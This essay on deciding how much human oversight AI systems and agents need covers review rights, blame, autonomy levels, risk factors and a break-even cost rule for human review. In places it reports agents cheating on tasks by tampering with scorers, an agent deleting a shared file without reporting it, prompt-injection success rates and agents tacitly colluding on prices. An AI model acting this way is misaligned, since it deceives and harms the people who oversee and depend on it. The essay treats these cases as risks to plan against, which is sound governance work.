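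Huq's most serious objection is that a right of review would harm some people. Huq cites evidence that human reviewers' overrides often reduce accuracy. People who were rightly rejected will also appeal, those with money or education may appeal more readily, and a reviewer can't easily tell true stories from false ones. A mistaken reversal may give a scarce benefit to someone who doesn't qualify while someone who does goes without. Huq would rather put the effort into testing and repairing the whole system, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of accuracy, due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

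This objection seems to defeat the conclusion in step 5 as a general rule, at least for predictions that a machine makes more accurately. It is weaker against a right of appeal. An audit that fixes the background check next year doesn't get Catherine Taylor housing now, and the agency may learn from her appeal that its records are bad. Huq accepts that individual complaints might help to diagnose such faults. So how much review is worth having depends on how often it corrects errors and how often it adds them.

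Responsibility doesn't require a person to decide each case either. If people choose the system, its data and its use, they can answer for those choices. Huq also leaves a substantial class of decisions to people on technical grounds. Machines shouldn't decide where there is too little data, where nothing measurable tracks what matters, or where the decision involves moral judgement. For instance, an employer with no good measure of job performance shouldn't have a machine evaluate its staff.

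Since Huq wrote, machines have become much better at producing reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for an AI tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and draft a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would review and sign it, cutting the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get written reasons and a human signature, but after five minutes the referee probably could not discuss those reasons. Signing would also be easier than disagreeing, because a referee who disagreed would have to revise the document and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

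### The moral crumple zone

If the tool's ruling is wrong, the referee is held responsible for it. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

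Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had known about clogged filters for weeks. Even so, newspapers blamed human error in their early headlines, meaning error by the operators and not by the people who designed the control room.

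The Air France pilots faced a similar trap. At times the aircraft's nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot rightly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. News reports still focused on the pilots' loss of control.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while the system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

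Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes in each case, but argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. The argument is about public perceptions, mostly American, rather than legal liability, and Elish adds that automation has made flying much safer overall. Not every accident follows this pattern. When a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known.

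Kandikatla and Radeljić note that in medicine both patients and clinicians can become scapegoats for an opaque system. Crootof and colleagues offer a usable test: blame is fair only if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Suppose the hiring firm names its recruiter as accountable for all 950 rejections and allows one eight-hour day to review them, or about 30 seconds for each file. The recruiter can fairly be blamed for ignoring an obvious mistake, but the manager who set the schedule should answer for mistakes the recruiter couldn't have found in 30 seconds. Naming a reviewer without deciding who answers for which mistakes gives the firm someone to blame but doesn't improve its decisions.

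### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. This goes further than asking for a person at particular decisions. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

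Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risk rises as people cede control. When an inaccurate model takes many steps instead of only answering a question, each mistake can build on the last. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and may find a way around the block. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help with less supervision, but they find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. They based these conclusions on published claims about agents, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as safety and privacy, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

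They illustrate the danger with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. They also argue that any artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control, even if people hope it would solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

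The proposal is narrower than its title suggests, though its boundary is unclear. A shop's recommendation software runs without a person in the loop but is well below the top of the scale. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test environment fits the description of the top level, yet it stays within predefined constraints. If the constraints are what matter, a deployer can follow the advice by limiting what the agent can do, without having a person approve each step.

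The strongest reply is that refusing automation also harms people. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes very well. People went back to choosing where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Each wasted excavation meant that some household with a bad pipe waited longer. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, raises the related worry that adding a person to a good system may make it slower, less consistent or more biased.

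The success of Flint's tool counts against assuming that the option with more human involvement is always safer. In 1980, a check took little time and a mistaken launch would have been irreversible. In Flint, a mistaken dig wasted money and a day's work, while the less accurate human process left people with defective pipes. But Flint's tool recommended where people should dig, so its success doesn't show that anyone should build an agent without constraints.

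## The factors that bear on the choice

Involving a person takes time and money, and whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. For most deployers, that harm falls somewhere between a wasted excavation in Flint and a mistaken missile launch. The guidance offers about a dozen factors to help them judge it.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

Severity can differ greatly between uses. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre contrasts a program that suggests when to reorder stock with a tool that ranks job applicants. If the stock program fails, a customer waits longer for a product or the shop buys too much. If the ranking tool fails, a suitable person loses the chance of a job, and the employer may be discriminating unlawfully against a whole group.

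The probability of harm can differ between groups even when its severity is the same. The centre also warns that diagnostic tools trained mostly on data from men may miss or misdiagnose illness in women. A missed heart attack is as dangerous for a man as for a woman, but such a tool is more likely to miss the woman's. An average error rate would hide this difference, so a hospital needs a separate rate for each group.

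PDPC's matrix combines the two factors. PDPC illustrates it with the online shop that makes automatic recommendations, in this case for food. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's needs. Its likelihood depends on how good the system is, but its severity is low because the customer needn't buy. PDPC concludes that the shop can leave people out of the loop, provided it regularly reassesses the harm.

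| | Low probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | No degree given | No degree given |
| **Low severity** | Out of the loop, in the shop example | Out of the loop, in the shop example |

The example covers only the bottom row, and only for a harm so slight that its frequency hardly matters. PDPC calls it a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases. The two mixed cells, where one factor is high and the other low, are a good place to start.

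Suppose a billing program overcharges one customer in five by $2. The harm to each customer is small but likely, which puts the program in the same cell as a shop's bad recommender. But with a million customers, each round of bills overcharges them by $400,000 in total. Having a person approve every bill would be impractical, but someone should monitor the totals and be able to suspend the program. This arrangement is called human-over-the-loop.

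Suppose a hospital's dosing software makes a fatal error once in 100,000 doses. Having a doctor approve every dose may be the right choice if a fatal dose would look wrong to a doctor. If it would look normal, the doctor's approval would mostly add delay, and a fixed limit on the dose might save more lives. The matrix puts both cases in the same cell. A deployer can use it to see that a case is serious, but choosing the human role also requires knowing what a person could notice and do.

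### When the probability is unknown

Deployers often have no reliable probability to put into the matrix, and a figure for one system may be useless for another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm could therefore move a task from the left of the matrix to the right just by replacing one model with another.

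Even these measurements are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also aren't a sample of any particular firm's work, so a 4% rate in the tests doesn't mean a recruiting agent will break the rules in 4% of its tasks.

The instructions an agent receives matter too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the strictest instructions. Earlier audits of the same benchmark reported much less cheating, but they didn't all count it the same way. NIST warns that its own counts of cheating show what its review tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model's behavior.

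A deployer can better estimate the probability of harm by running the system on its own past cases before the results affect anyone, but the number of tests limits what it can learn. If an agent completes 300 independent test tasks without breaking a rule, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the true rate on similar tasks is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. For a harm that would be intolerable even once in 10,000 tasks, the deployer would need about 30,000 clean tests, and few deployers have that many. It then makes more sense to treat the probability as unknown and base the choice on how severe and permanent the harm would be.

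### The kind of harm

PDPC says the severity and probability of harm are generally among the more important factors. It also lists whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible, whether the affected person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre uses an autonomous forklift and a bank's loan software as examples, and together they show why it matters whether a harm is physical. The forklift can crush a worker in a second, so a person needs a way to stop it immediately, and an appeal afterwards is little help. The loan software causes no physical injury, but intangible harm can still be serious, because a wrongful refusal can cause a family to lose its home. A person usually has time to review the refusal before that happens. Intangible harm is also easier to miss, because everyone on the site sees a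 forklift hit someone, while a refused borrower may never learn that the data was wrong.

How reversible an action is depends on its consequences. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends e-mails to outsiders. Changing a record back may not undo the harm if the change has already led to a contract or a sale. The hiring firm can restore a rejected applicant's file in a moment, but the applicant may have accepted another job by then.

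Recourse is the affected person's ability to get a mistake corrected. The same reversible mistake may affect two applicants, but one receives an e-mail explaining that software screened the application and naming someone to contact, while the other hears nothing. Only the first has much chance of getting back into the process. A firm that counts a harm as reversible should therefore check who would ask for the reversal and how they would know to ask.

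Most of the trouble that users report with agents seems to be recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, meaning no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session in which nothing went wrong. The percentages are shares of complaints, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how often an agent will do permanent damage.

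Some harm appears only when many decisions are considered together. IMDA warns that if competing shops use agents to set prices, the agents could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without anyone telling them to collude. A manager can usually judge whether one shop's price is sensible, but might see nothing wrong here because each price would match what competitors charge. Someone would need to look at prices across the market, and adding approvals at a single shop wouldn't provide that.

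The delay before anyone notices a failure also matters, because harm accumulates in the meantime. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre treats a long delay as increasing the risk of an autonomous system. Suppose a system makes mistakes that harm four people a day. It will have harmed four people if staff notice the fault by the first evening, but about 360 if they find it only at a quarterly review. Better monitoring can therefore reduce harm as much as an approval step would, and at a lower cost.

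How often people should review a system depends on how quickly its surroundings change. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide developed with the Singaporean authorities, contrasts a model that recognises cats with one that detects phishing e-mails. The phishing model needs more frequent review because fraudsters change their methods, while cats look much the same from year to year. The guide also suggests alerting staff when a model's performance deteriorates or when its incoming data drifts too far from its training data.

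### What the system can reach

The remaining factors come mainly from IMDA's framework for agents, where the danger depends heavily on what the software can read, change and contact.

An agent that looks up customers' accounts can leak their details, unlike one that uses only public information. The risk is greater if the agent has a persistent memory, because it may carry personal data from one session into another. Having a person approve the final output won't necessarily prevent this. A recruiter who approves an e-mail to one of 1,000 applicants can see what the e-mail contains, but not what the agent has stored about the others. Even modest uses can involve sensitive data. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre illustrates the data factor with a small business's chatbot that confirms customers' contact details.

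An agent with write access to a database may alter or delete records, which an agent with read-only access can't do. Faisal describes a run from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent was freeing up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. With read access alone, the agent could have listed files for a person to delete, and that person could have asked the other team first.

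Exposure to outside systems makes failure both more likely and more harmful. IMDA contrasts an agent that consults an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff with one that searches the web. A web page may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has written in the hope that the agent will follow it as an instruction. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, participants in a test the company described in March 2026 made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. An agent connected to outside services can also send them confidential data or overwhelm them with requests.

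The hiring firm's ranking tool is exposed to such attacks even though it never goes online, because every CV comes from outside and an applicant could hide an instruction in one. A recruiter who reads only the rejected files wouldn't catch an applicant who had tricked the tool into a high ranking.

A model's record on one kind of failure is a poor guide to its record on another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI models in Gray Swan's tests, yet Faisal reports that the Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. A deployer needs test results for the kind of failure that would be dangerous in its own use.

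### Complexity and opacity

A complicated task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. IMDA contrasts extracting the action points from a meeting transcript with applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests for information. The number of steps matters as well as their difficulty. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one error. A person who checks only the final result may not be able to tell where an error began.

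The system around the task can be complex too. A single agent that follows a fixed sequence is easier to predict than several that make decisions together and hand work to each other. In a supply chain, for instance, one agent might invent a stock figure that leads others to order far too much. Agents with different goals can also conflict. One may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. Testing each agent separately might not reveal either problem, so the deployer should test them together and consider adding a checkpoint where one agent's output becomes another's input.

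Opacity limits what the deployer can find out about a system. A firm that builds and maintains its own agent can inspect the agent's records and knows when somebody has changed it. A firm that buys one may not know what information it relies on or where it stores conversations. The buyer therefore has less evidence for estimating the risk, even though the bought agent may be much more reliable than anything the firm could build. It can ask the supplier for logs and test results, or run the product alongside its existing process for a while. If neither is possible, it should plan for the higher end of its risk estimate. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre adds that AI systems with little transparency may be inappropriate where the law requires an organisation to give reasons for a decision.

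### Whether a person can review the decisions at all

The ride-hailing company Grab, one of PDPC's examples, uses a model to match passengers with drivers. The model makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, and Grab reasoned that having a person review each one would be inefficient and costly for customers. Grab also considered how likely and how severe the harm would be if the model worked poorly, and found that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. It therefore kept people out of the loop but continues to review the model's performance.

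The decision seems right, but it needs both reasons to support it. If a reviewer took ten seconds to check each trip, Grab would need about 833 reviewers working at any moment, and every passenger would wait longer for a car. That is a strong reason not to review each trip. But if a welfare agency's program stopped 5,000 people's benefits a minute, reviewing each decision would be just as impractical, and letting the decisions take effect unchecked would still be inexcusable. The agency should process fewer cases or keep the program from stopping payments by itself.

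When review is infeasible, a deployer can reasonably leave the person out if the harm is slight, but grave harm is a reason not to deploy the system in that form. PDPC's list of factors doesn't draw this distinction, but its framework elsewhere advises organisations to consider alternatives without AI if using AI ethically would cost more than the expected benefits. IMDA similarly says that agents don't suit every use, and that a fixed workflow may sometimes be better. Feasibility also depends partly on the deployer's earlier choices. The imaginary agency, for example, didn't have to decide 5,000 cases a minute.

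"Harm to life" is a narrow test for Grab's allocations as well. If the model consistently gave some drivers worse trips, they would earn less, though nobody would be in physical danger. No reviewer could see this in a single trip, so the continuing review of the model would have to compare drivers' earnings.

The World Economic Forum considers feasibility together with usefulness. It suggests keeping a person in the loop when human judgement can significantly improve a decision, such as how to price a million-dollar commodity bid. It suggests leaving people out of the loop when a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions, such as how many spare parts an airline will need, as long as the organisation can explain the system simply to the people concerned.

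Between these cases, the deployer can have staff review only the results in which the model has low confidence. If 1% of Grab's allocations fell below the confidence threshold, reviewers would have 50 to check each minute, which about eight people could handle at ten seconds each. The guide calls this human-over-the-loop, though under PDPC's definition a person is in the loop for any result that waits for approval. The method works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because reviewers won't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

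For safety-critical systems, PDPC also advises providing for human control or a safe shutdown. This advice applies whatever the probability of failure, so it partly fills the top row of the matrix. It also qualifies PDPC's remark that keeping a human in the loop would be impractical in driverless vehicles, because a car can have a way to pull over even if nobody can approve each steering decision. The World Economic Forum suggests designing safety-critical systems to return to a safe state after a failure, and to flag cases for human review when the data falls outside the range the model was trained on.

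### Autonomy as both a cause of risk and a choice

IMDA lists an agent's autonomy among the factors that make failure more likely. An agent that follows a set procedure is more predictable than one that uses its own judgement at every step. But IMDA also says that autonomy depends partly on the level of human involvement, which is what the deployer is trying to choose. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's screening questions have the same difficulty, because one of them is whether the system makes decisions without meaningful human oversight. A "yes" indicates a higher risk.

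A firm that uses such a score to choose the human role can reason in a circle, because the score depends on that role. An agent that rejects applicants without approval scores as high-risk, so the firm adds a recruiter to approve rejections. The score then falls, and a manager concludes that the recruiter isn't needed.

To avoid this problem, the firm can decide before the assessment how freely the agent may choose its own steps, leaving only the human checks undecided. It can then assess the inherent risk once, assuming no human checks, and estimate the residual risk separately for each degree of human involvement it is considering. Dayos similarly scores each type of IT request first, then uses the score to set the agent's autonomy.

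For the firm's 950 rejections, the comparison might look like this:

| Candidate degree | Wrongful rejections that would remain | What the check would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | All of them, until an audit finds the fault | Nothing beyond the audit |
| Over the loop, with an hour to stop each e-mail | Those the recruiter misses or doesn't reach in time | A recruiter on duty whenever the tool runs |
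| In the loop for a random 95 | Most of those outside the sample, unless the firm acts on what it finds | A few hours' work and a short delay for those 95 |
| In the loop for all 950 | Those the recruiter fails to recognise | Several days' work and slower replies for everyone |

The second column depends on how well the recruiter catches errors, so the firm shouldn't assume the residual risk in the last row is close to zero. Reviewers may also introduce their own errors and become less careful as the number of requests grows.

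IMDA's framework uses a slightly different order. It advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions, evaluate the residual risk, and then design human oversight once they have decided to go ahead. It also calls the process iterative, so a deployer should estimate the risk again for each human role it is considering. Otherwise it may reject a use that one well-placed human approval would have made acceptable, or accept a use because it counted on a review that turns out to be impractical.

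### Commercial aims and other people's losses

In PDPC's method, the organisation's commercial aims and corporate values, rather than any of these factors, determine how much risk is acceptable. Those values may reflect the norms of the places where it operates. A gaming advertisement may be acceptable in one country and not in another, so a company might reasonably have a person approve advertisements in only one of them. The World Economic Forum adds the organisation's appetite for risk, the experience of its clients' customers and the cost of operating the system. For example, a bank might be quicker to interrupt a shopper's payment than a company's, because interrupting a company's payment could delay its payroll.

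Cost and speed are legitimate considerations. An organisation that ignored costs could not keep its system running for long, and the people it serves can also benefit from speed. Grab's passengers want a car quickly, and an applicant may prefer an answer this week to a more careful one next month.

The organisation is often weighing its own savings against somebody else's loss. Suppose the hiring firm would need 32 hours to review its 950 rejections at two minutes each, and would find ten strong applicants by doing so. Skipping the review would save the firm most of a working week and lose it very little, because it still has 50 good candidates to choose from. The ten applicants would lose a chance at the job, so the severity may be high for them even though it is low for the firm. PDPC's matrix measures harm to whomever the decision is about, which here means the applicants, but the firm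 still decides how much that harm counts against its own convenience.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre argues that organisations which protect people from harm also protect themselves, and notes that they often analyse risks in terms of reputational damage, regulatory breaches and commercial losses. This argument works when the harm is visible. A forklift accident, for example, brings investigators and reporters, so the site's owner has good reason to prevent it. But if ten rejected applicants never learn what happened, the firm won't lose customers or be fined.

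Corporate values are meant to fill that gap, and in a conscientious firm they may, but the people who interpret them usually also have to meet the budget. A firm can make the weighing fairer by recording the harm to applicants separately, before anyone calculates the savings, and by finding out how serious applicants think that harm is. PDPC suggests asking who is most vulnerable and how to get feedback from those affected. The World Economic Forum suggests listing everyone with a stake in the system and testing it with groups of customers or members of the public. For a hiring tool, those groups should include people whom the tool would reject, since the candidates it puts forward have little reason to complain.

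## Combining the factors into a decision

Once a deployer has estimated how likely and how harmful its system's mistakes are, it can decide whether to add a human check by comparing what a review would save on an average case with what the review would cost. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed an early criterion of this kind for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the losses and gains from wrong and right decisions.

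### The break-even rule

For a person who checks a system's decisions, the calculation needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the system gets a case wrong |
| L | The loss if that mistake takes effect |
| d | The chance that a reviewer catches the mistake |
| f | The chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision |
| M | The loss from overturning a correct decision |
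| c | The cost of one review |

A review helps only if the system is wrong and the reviewer notices. That happens with probability p × d and saves L, so the average saving is p × d × L. The deployer pays c for every review, whatever the reviewer finds. The review also does harm when the system is right and the reviewer overturns it, which costs (1 − p) × f × M on average. Review therefore pays when

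p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but combines the reviewer's two kinds of mistake into a single error rate after review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler standard version, in which review always prevents the loss. Review is then worthwhile whenever p is greater than c/L. If the chance of a fault is 30%, for example, a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

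### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a retailer's AI agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month. It gets 2% wrong, and each mistake costs $200. A reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions, at a loss of $40 each. A review takes three minutes and costs $3.

The average review saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $200, or $2.80. It costs $3 plus 0.98 × 0.01 × $40, or about $3.39. Reviewing every request would therefore lose the retailer about 59 cents per request, or $5,920 a month.

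The simpler rule would have given the opposite answer, because 2% is more than $3/$200, or 1.5%. That rule leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Reviewing everything would raise the share of correct decisions from 98% to 98.4%, but the improvement would cost more than it is worth.

With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even when a mistake costs about $242. If reviewers caught only 30% of mistakes, the break-even loss would rise to about $565. A retailer that assumes its staff catch nearly every mistake may pay for review that costs more than it saves. d is usually harder to measure than the cost of a reviewer's time.

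### Reviewing only some cases

The retailer can review just some of the requests. Suppose the agent's confidence score, or a separate program, flags 10% of the requests, and these contain 60% of the mistakes. Of the 1,000 flagged requests, 120 are wrong, so p among them is 12%. Each review of a flagged request saves $16.80 on average and costs about $3.35. Among the other 9,000 requests, p is about 0.9%, and a review would save about $1.24.

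| | No review | Review everything | Review the flagged 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistakes that take effect | 200 | 60 | 116 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 98 | About 9 |
| Reviewers' time | None | 500 hours | 50 hours |
| Total monthly cost, including losses | $40,000 | $45,920 | About $26,550 |

Selective review is the cheapest option, but it lets through nearly twice as many of the agent's mistakes as full review does. Whether that is acceptable depends on who the mistakes harm. If the $200 includes only the retailer's losses, the table leaves out any losses to customers.

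The result also depends on how well the flags identify mistakes. If the retailer flagged 1,000 requests at random, only 2% of the decisions would be wrong, and reviewing them would lose money, just as reviewing everything does. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI agents' work and passes some of it to a language model for review, separates the screen's detection rate from its rate of false escalations. In the refund example, the screen flags 60% of wrong decisions and about 9% of correct ones. *Jev-LiteMAS* also warns that the error rate must be measured on natural work, not on tests with planted errors. If the retailer tried its screen on a test set in which half the decisions were wrong, about 87% of the flagged cases would be mistakes, compared with 12% in real use.

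One threshold may not suit every decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Its illustrative weights treat missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is safe should go to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction that the river is too warm should go when that chance exceeds 33%. The retailer might set a lower threshold for refusing a refund than for paying one, if a wrongful refusal does more harm.

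A deployer should compare screens by the total cost of the decisions they lead to, because a more sophisticated screen isn't necessarily better. Yu and colleagues built a screen from six kinds of signal, and it ranked the likely errors slightly better than the prediction software's own confidence did. But it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for a simple rule based on confidence, and its total cost was 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for the simple rule.

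Staff time also limits how much a firm can review. With only 30 hours a month, the retailer could review 600 requests, and it should choose those with the largest expected saving. Each additional hour then saves less than the one before. Reviews can quickly use up this time in an unfamiliar setting. When Yu and colleagues applied their system to ten other river stations, a safeguard against unfamiliar data sent every case to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only on the assumption that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

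### Reversibility and delay

Being able to reverse mistakes lowers L, but only if someone notices them. If the retailer could reverse 90% of the agent's mistakes for $10 each and still lost $200 on each of the rest, the average loss would fall to $29. That is below the break-even loss of about $40 for flagged requests, so even those would not be worth reviewing beforehand.

Delay raises c because a customer whose refund waits two days for approval bears a cost that isn't included in the reviewer's wages. If the retailer valued the delay at $1 a case, selective review would still save much more than it costs, while reviewing everything would lose even more money. Requiring approval delays every case it covers, including those the agent got right, but auditing after payment delays none.

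Delay can also rise steeply as reviewers get busier. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a queue to model a team that checks AI output. One term in its formula for the average wait is the share of the team's capacity in use divided by the share that is spare, which is 1 when the team is half busy and 9 when it is 90% busy. When the team is busier, each minute spent on one case holds up more of the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total loss checks only the riskier cases, and checks them less thoroughly.

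This can make checking laxest when mistakes are most common. In one worked case, as risky drafts become more frequent, the chance of error needed to trigger any review rises from about 11% to 33%. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement of real reviewers. Even so, if refund requests surge after the holidays, the retailer should plan for more reviewers or let the queue of undecided requests grow, rather than leave tired staff to decide which cases to skip.

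### When the inputs can't bear the weight

Average losses are a poor guide to decisions about rare disasters. Suppose the refund agent could also expose every customer's payment details, at a cost of $2 million, and a reviewer would catch this 70% of the time. If the chance of a leak is one in a million per request, each review prevents an average of $1.40 in losses, which is less than the review costs. If the chance is one in 100,000, each review prevents $14 in losses, and the retailer should review every request. The retailer can't reliably tell from experience which figure is right, because with 120,000 requests a year, it would have about a 30% chance of a year without a leak even at the higher rate. It would do better to keep the agent away from stored payment details, so that the decision depends much less on the disputed probability.

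Ordinary error rates are uncertain too. In the refund example, reviewing every decision is worth the cost once p reaches about 2.4%. If the retailer audited 1,000 decisions and found 20 mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%, so the audit wouldn't show whether full review was worthwhile. The case for reviewing the flagged 10% is much stronger, because p there is 12%, well above the same threshold. A deployer should repeat its calculation with pessimistic and optimistic figures, and be wary of any choice that a small change in those figures would reverse.

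*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI model that reviewed AI drafts and whose checking depended sharply on the error rate it was given. Its instructions put each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 4.5%. When the stated rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three in four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. A deployer who gave such a reviewer an outdated error rate could unintentionally switch off most of the checking.

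Combining different kinds of mistake into one weighted average can also favour the system that is worse on something critical, as Lonkar proves. For example, with ten equally weighted measures, a system that scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth averages 90%. It ranks above a system that scores 85% on all ten, even if the tenth measure is whether the system reads payment amounts correctly.

Lonkar's remedy is to set a maximum error rate for each critical item beforehand and reject any system not shown to stay within every maximum. The plausible upper limit of the error rate, not just the observed rate, must be below the maximum. The deployer needs more clean test cases if the cases aren't independent, as may be the case with several invoices from the same supplier.

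### Rights as limits on the calculation

Some people object to putting rights into this calculation at all. They would say that if an applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination, an employer may not violate it just because a review costs $3 more than the expected harm. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) makes a related distinction about EU law, between a rights-based assessment and a purely risk–benefit one, which places all interests, including economic ones, on the same level and trades them off.

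The usual reply is that the deployer should treat rights as constraints and set them before it calculates anything. The retailer could require that every customer whose refund the agent refuses can appeal to a person, and that customers who write in imperfect English are not wrongly refused more often than others. It would then look for the cheapest arrangement that meets both conditions. If it found none, it would have to change the system or stop using it, however large the savings. Lonkar treats critical error limits in the same way, and adds that a deployer must not relax its threshold after seeing the test results.

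This reply works well for a right to a hearing, which the retailer either provides or doesn't, but less well for a right not to suffer a certain kind of mistake. Every system and reviewer makes mistakes, so the retailer has to decide how many wrongful refusals to tolerate, and cost is likely to influence that number. Setting the limit first makes the choice visible and stops a manager from loosening the limit case by case. But when the retailer sets its own limit, the people who would suffer from the mistakes still have no say unless it asks them.

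### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Dayos, the business-automation company, made a similar decision without putting figures on everything. Before its IT agent went live, as IMDA describes, the company scored every type of request on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Could anyone undo the action? Could a person realistically review it at each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

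| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
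| 10%: high severity, hard to reverse | Releasing software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The first two questions concern L, and the third concerns whether review is feasible and what it costs. None covers how often the agent is wrong or how often an engineer would notice. That omission was understandable before launch, when the company had little experience, but a few months of audits and approvals should provide those figures. Dayos says it will reconsider the third tier as safeguards, such as agents that check one another's work, prove effective in real use.

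The boundaries between tiers depend on judgement. Access requests are in the automated tier and changes to permissions are in the closed one, although granting access often means changing a permission. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't reverse the disclosure of anything already read. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so it could treat a dangerous one as routine. An audit that samples only routine requests might catch this, but not until the agent has acted.

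The case study doesn't report how many requests the agent got wrong, what the audits found, how many fixes the engineers rejected or how long they spent on each. The only financial result it reports is that replacing the old ticketing software cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. That figure leaves out the cost of staff time and mistakes. Dayos also sells the platform it used to build the agent. The case shows that a firm can quickly apply the three questions to real work, but it gives no evidence that 60% is the right share to automate.

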